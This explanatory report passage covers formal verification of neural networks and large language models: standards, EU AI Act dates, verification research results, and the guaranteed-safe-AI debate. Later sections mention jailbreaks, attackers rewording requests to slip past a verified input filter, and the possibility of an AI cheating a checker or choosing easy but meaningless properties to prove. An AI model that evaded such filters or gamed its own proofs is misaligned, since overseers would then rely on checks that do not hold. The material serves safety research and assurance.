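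Other guidance for vehicles suggests why a strict requirement would be premature. University of York's *Verification of the learned model* describes research on formal methods for learned models as in its infancy, and notes that most of it concerns robustness around individual inputs. A car maker would usually need to verify broader properties. *Tests and audit requirements*, from the French research project PRISSMA, does suggest requirements for formal methods and a protocol for applying them, but it is a project report and is not binding.

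The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is more directly relevant because it is entirely about using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC (2023) covers stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability properties. Stability is close to local robustness, while reachability is closer to the closed-loop analyses of aircraft encounters. The methods include solvers, model checking and abstract interpretation (the family that includes bound propagation).

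A developer that adopts this standard commits itself to formal methods, but adoption is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The standard can still give both sides of a project common terms for the property and the method. It does not specify which robustness property matters for a particular product.

### The EU AI Act and its moving dates

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as safety components in transport infrastructure and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, and calls for measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. A proof of local robustness would be relevant evidence on the last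 point, but the article does not require one.

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing the rules for those sectors. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements. An aircraft developer should therefore follow EASA's rulemaking, while the developer of a surgical robot has to comply with the AI Act itself.

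The original law would have applied the high-risk duties from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Council of the EU gave its final approval to the amended rules in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Developers can find the exact dates for their products in the amended law. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

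The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Document | Status | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and ForMuLA | not binding; rules in preparation | EASA accepts it in principle but does not require it |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft | absent from the committee's 2025 slides |
| FAA roadmap | plan | optional; an applicant could propose it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary | optional evidence in an assurance argument |
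| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | voluntary | the subject of the standard |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | law; high-risk duties postponed | optional evidence of robustness |

### Approvals that relied on proof

Proofs have already helped to get conventional aircraft software approved. In 2009, Jean Souyris and colleagues described how Airbus had used formal proof in place of some unit tests for the A380's software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, sets out how developers can count formal analysis toward certification. Regulators therefore accept mathematical proof in principle. But nobody can trace a neural network's weights to the requirements they implement, as an assessor can with each part of a conventional program. This is a large part of why the joint committee is writing a new standard.

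None of the neural network cases described so far includes an approval of this kind. The Reluplex team worked on a prototype, Refaeli and colleagues do not report that any authority has approved the wildfire detector, and EASA presents the bearing estimator as a demonstration. Approval files are often confidential, so a product could have relied on such a proof without the public knowing. A developer should still assume that its case may be the first its authority has seen.

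This makes it risky to finish the proofs before talking to the authority. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises late in certification. In one of these discussions, a verification team could present two or three draft properties, the planned input ranges and the method for checking certificates, and ask which claim each proof would support. If the authority also needs an error rate from flight tests, the developer can plan those tests before spending its budget on verification.

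## Large language models and the frontier developers

Most of the networks described so far take a few physical quantities or a single image and return an output that an engineer can set a limit on. The frontier developers (the companies with the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) mainly build large language models. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and replaces each one with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. It then calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly every step makes verification harder, and faster computers would solve only some of the problems.

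### Size and attention

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 124 million parameters. The image classifier VGG16 has more, and α,β-CROWN settled every query on it, so size alone does not stop verifiers. Bound propagation is also getting faster. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) work out in advance which parts of the calculation depend only on a network's architecture, so that a verifier doesn't repeat them for every query. Their program ran DeepPoly, a method similar to CROWN, on a version of VGG16 with 13.6 million units, while the earlier DeepPoly programs they tested completed networks of at most about 968,000 units. The resulting bounds may still be too loose to prove a property.

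Frontier models are far larger than either network. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, more than 80 times the memory of the GPU that most competition teams used. Developers often split large models by giving each GPU a few successive layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that this split does not suit CROWN, which works back through all the layers in one pass. The GPUs would have to send each other whole weight matrices at every step.

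*Attention* is a harder problem. An attention layer replaces each token's values with a weighted average of values from several tokens, and the weights depend on the text. If the tokens have scores a₁ to aₙ, the weights are

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

Each score is a sum of products in which both factors vary with the input. If x ranges from −1 to 1, then x × x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated computes a range of −1 to 1.

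The weights are related too, because they add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, whose limits are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the first weight is always larger than the second. If it uses only the separate limits, the proof fails, because both weights could be 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first is always larger.

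Their method tracks both kinds of relation. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, it certified that small changes to the input would not change which token received the most attention in 47.9% of cases. Intervals certified 26.9% and CROWN 0.2%. A search for counterexamples showed that the true share could be as high as 78.1%, so even the best method may have missed many cases after only two of the model's 12 layers. *Vertex-Softmax*, another 2026 paper, also describes a method intended to give tighter bounds for attention.

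### Text as an input

Verifiers work best when inputs vary continuously, like a temperature, but text consists of discrete tokens. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) puts the number of 20-token sequences available to an attacker at about 10⁹⁰. One of the aircraft networks has roughly as many ReLU combinations, and Reluplex avoided checking nearly all of them. A large number of cases therefore doesn't make verification impossible if the verifier can rule out many at once.

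To verify a language model, a verifier needs a description of the allowed texts that is much shorter than a list of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only the model's outputs may have to try every text up to the maximum length. It proposes restricting the property to texts that follow a pattern, such as a formal grammar. A developer could then verify a model that reads dates or commands in a fixed format, but not one that accepts anything a user might type.

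Researchers often draw a box around the embedding of each token instead, and treat the text like the pixels of an image. The boxes are usually tiny. Zhang and colleagues allow each number in an embedding to change by up to 0.001 or 0.002, which they estimate at 3 to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. Such a box contains no other text, so a proof about it shows that the calculation is stable, but not that the model treats two differently worded requests alike.

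A verifier can include real alternatives to a word by using a larger region. It can take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all the word's synonyms. This region also contains many points that match no word, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text. Adding or deleting words is even harder to handle, because it changes the position of every later word. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) handle such changes in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* by rewriting a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time.

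### Long answers, tools and memory

A proof that a model's next token stays the same covers only that token. The model then adds the token to the text, and the verifier needs another proof for the next one, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 proofs. If one fails, the verifier has to follow two or more possible texts from there. Most products also pick tokens partly at random, so the text can branch even when the input is fixed.

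For small vocabularies, a verifier can follow all the branches. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes this for a small GPT-2-style model that takes the description of a mechanical part and lists the manufacturing steps. The method turns the model's choices into a chain of states with probabilities and checks requirements on the chain. Suppose the chance of polishing a part before drilling it must stay below 1%. If the model starts with polishing 0.5% of the time and with milling 20% of the time, and polishing comes right after milling in 3% of the milling cases, these two paths alone total 1.1% and the requirement fails.

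There are at most 100,000 sequences of length five when there are ten possible steps, but about 3 × 10²³ with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The result also applies to only one part description at a time, so the researchers report the share of descriptions that pass.

Recurrent networks allow proofs for inputs of any length because they summarise all earlier input in a state of fixed size. If the next state is half the old state plus an input between 0 and 1, a state that starts between 0 and 2 stays there however long the text is. The same reasoning showed that the heating controller always keeps the room within a fixed temperature range. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports such certificates, valid for every text length, for networks with two layers of 64 units. Most leading language models rely on attention, which uses the earlier tokens themselves,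 so the technique does not apply to them directly.

Tools and memory make a language model part of a closed loop. An AI agent may read a web page, run a program, and save notes that it will read next week. Closed-loop verification needs a model of the surroundings, such as the equation for the heated room, but there is no equation for what people will publish on the web. However, the developer can put ordinary software between the agent and its tools, such as a program that blocks every payment above £100. Engineers can verify that program with established methods, without analysing the language model.

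### "Harmful" and "deceptive" have no formula

Even a perfect verifier would need a precisely defined property to prove. "The output never contains this password" is easy to define because a simple program can check it. Harm is harder to define because the same instructions for growing bacteria may be routine in a hospital laboratory and dangerous elsewhere. Deception is harder still because it depends on how the output compares with information inside the model, which researchers cannot yet read reliably.

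In a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, Xue proposes a formal account of when a language model follows the rules in its instructions, and finds that real *jailbreaks* (inputs that get a model to break its rules) resemble what the theory predicts. This can make "follows the rule" precise for rules that can be written in logic, but a rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon" still leaves "help" undefined.

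A developer could also define a property by the internal features that activate when a model processes a dangerous request. This would work only if those features, and the labels people give them, remain reliable when the request is reworded.

### What researchers have proved

The results so far concern small models, single layers or narrow tasks:

| Network | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers | accuracy over all inputs is at least a stated value | proved for 151 networks |
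| GPT-2 small | the next token stays the same when each embedding value changes by up to 0.002 | certified for 20 of 50 texts, using an estimated error |
| Single layers of GPT-2 small | a simpler stand-in stays within a computed distance of the layer's values | limits for every layer, loose in later ones |
| A rebuilt model of GPT-2's size | one circuit chooses the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one | proved for 1,280 prompts |

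Jason Gross and colleagues published the first of these in 2024. A transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, but the number of inputs grows too quickly for this to work on larger models. The team used explanations of how the networks work to write shorter proofs. Explanations that matched a network more closely gave a tighter bound on its accuracy. The main difficulty was the small errors that no explanation covered, because a proof has to assume they add up in the worst possible way.

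Zhang and colleagues' result comes closest to verifying an ordinary language model from input to output, though only for inputs eight tokens long. For 45 of 50 texts, the method certified that the model's first choice would stay ahead of the other 19 leading tokens. With the remaining 50,237 tokens included, it certified only 20 texts. This is not a strict proof, because the calculation relies on an error that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. They searched for counterexamples and found none, which is encouraging but does not rule them out.

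Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine the networks that researchers use to read a language model's internal features. These networks imitate part of a layer with units that are easier to label. In one example, a request about a culture most strongly activates features related to growing a pathogen. Replacing one word with a synonym makes features related to workplace culture the most active instead, and an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

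The researchers measured this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording. For one type of GPT-2 stand-in, replacing a single word left about eight or nine of the 20 in common at the worst layer, and rewording the whole sentence left about two. This is partly due to the language model itself, since single-word changes altered its next token in 21% of cases.

For the proofs, Ladner and Althoff combined a layer and its stand-in into one network that outputs the difference between them, which a verifier can bound like any other output. Training the stand-in with verification in mind lowered the bound by about 90% at GPT-2's layer 6, but the proofs still guaranteed only two or three of the top 20 features.

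Each proof covers a region around the values that sample rewordings produced at that layer, but doesn't show that every rewording produces values inside the region. To verify the whole model, the researchers would have to prove that each block's outputs stay inside the region assumed for the next block, using the assume-guarantee method described earlier. At layer 6, the region is about a fifth of the size it would need to be. The team also applied the layer-by-layer method to newer models such as Llama 3.2 1B, but says that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

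For the last result in the table, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changed the model itself, replacing several operations that are hard to verify and swapping selected attention heads for short programs. Replacing the operations raised the model's prediction loss by about 2%. In the finished model, a path with three connections decides between a single and a double quotation mark, and a solver proved it correct on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the prompts would have been enough to check those answers, but the solver also proved that they stay correct when the values just before the output change slightly.

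Somani says that this verifies a rebuilt model, not the original. The method worked much less well for brackets, a nearly identical task, where the exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. So a developer could not assume that other behaviours would reduce to three connections.

### A verified filter in front of an unverified model

Developers can also verify a small network that filters requests before they reach the language model. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP tests this idea, and related work by Casadio and colleagues describes how to certify text classifiers. One group of classifiers detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another detects medical questions. A large network turns each sentence into an embedding, which software reduces to 30 numbers, and a small classifier takes these numbers as input.

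Each query checks whether the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around the numbers that represent a sentence and its variations. α,β-CROWN settled all of these queries in 2026, finding counterexamples to about 60% of the properties. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

Suppose a company uses such a filter to give medical questions a fixed reply. A proof guarantees that if a question's 30 numbers fall inside a certain box, the user gets the fixed reply. It doesn't guarantee that a new wording will fall inside the box, because that depends on the large network that produces the embedding, which nobody has verified. An attacker can look for wordings that fall outside the box.

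The proof also doesn't cover the language model's answers to requests that pass the filter, and even a harmless question can get a dangerous answer. A second filter could check the answers before the user sees them, but it would have the same weakness with wording, and a long answer can be harmful as a whole even if each sentence is harmless. The first filter is useful in the way a monitor is for a controller, as long as nobody describes the whole chatbot as verified.

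### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, which would avoid defining "harmful" one text at a time. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification within the model. For the heating controller, the model would be the equation for the room, the specification would be the limit of 25 degrees, and the verifier would produce the closed-loop proof.

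Andrew Dickson replied the same year that the hard part is modelling the physical world, not the verifier. A proof is about symbols, so it is only as good as the match between those symbols and the world. For many of the dangers people worry about, nobody can write an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions. To prove that a DNA synthesiser never produces anything harmful, for example, engineers would need a model of what every possible sequence does in a human body.

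Supporters answer that the model need not be exact. The heating engineers could try to prove their property for every rate of heat loss between 15% and 25% an hour, instead of assuming exactly 20%. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, includes this kind of uncertainty, along with specifications that only limit the probability of harm. It also proposes monitors that compare the real world with the model while the system runs.

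These answers work well when only a few things matter. A range of heat-loss rates doesn't cover somebody opening a window, but a monitor would soon detect the falling temperature, and the thermostat could take over. For a general-purpose chatbot, the model would have to include what millions of people might do with the chatbot's answers, and the harm could come months after the monitor had any chance to act. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against guarantees for general-purpose systems than against those for a power grid or a heating system.

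The Safeguarded AI programme has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind a *gatekeeper*, which would allow only actions with a proof of safety, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only in this way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway.

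Ammann, who has since become director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on software tools for proofs and on cybersecurity. On its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results.

The new focus avoids much of the critics' objection, although ARIA gives different reasons for it and does not present it as a concession. A program's behaviour is far easier to model than a human body or an economy, and engineers have verified software before. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter. That software was conventional, so its success is not evidence that anyone can verify a language model.

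### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems have become much better at formal proof, as OpenAI's machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed in October 2026. They can already help with verification. An AI agent wrote most of the verifier Vibecheck, and Ladner and Althoff used AI to write computer-checked versions of the proofs behind their method. Such a proof can rule out a mistake in the rule for bounding an operation.

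AI could also look for the intermediate conditions that assume-guarantee proofs need. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy for this, because a small checker rejects any condition that fails. Dalrymple also thinks such a checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case.

Better provers still have limits, however. Verification is NP-complete, so unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, some true properties of networks have no short proof in any system of logic, and no AI could find one. This is a worst-case result, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that the property a language model's developer cares about will have a short proof. Gross and colleagues' unexplained errors are an early sign of the problem, even in tiny models.

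One way around this is to produce the network and the proof together. Somani did so by rebuilding a circuit, and *Spec2Weights* (2026) considers networks that a language model writes from a specification. Where someone can state exactly what the code should do, it may be better to have the AI write ordinary code with a proof instead of using a network.

A better prover also cannot make a false property true. Language models do give harmful answers to some inputs, and a verifier with a sound definition of "harmful" would return a counterexample. A better prover doesn't help if the property is wrong, either. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If the same AI writes the property and the proof, it may choose a property that is easy to prove but means little, as human teams sometimes do. People would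 still have to read the property closely, and a thousand pages of formal definitions could hide a mistake as easily as a program could.

### What a frontier developer could verify now

None of the results above covers a current product of a frontier developer. The Munich teams that produced the GPT-2 results used weights that companies had already published, so they needed no access or cooperation. A developer that announced a formally verified language model would be claiming much more than these methods can prove. Judging the claim would require knowing the exact property, the set of allowed texts, the length of the answers covered, and whether any step relied on an estimate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators provide for tests and reviews, not proofs, so they would not settle such a claim.

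Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining a block to make it more stable when its outputs don't fit inside the region assumed for the next block. Outsiders can try this on a small public model, but only the developer can do it for a product and measure any loss of ability. A first project could use one of the developer's own small models, with a fixed input format and a one-token answer, such as a classifier that labels log entries.

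For products already in use, the components around the model are more promising targets for verification. Neural network verifiers suit components such as filters with few inputs. Conventional program proofs suit the code that checks an agent's permissions and the software that separates a user's instructions from text found on a web page. A proof that an agent can never delete a customer's files without a signed approval would hold whatever text the language model produced, as long as every route to the files went through the verified code.
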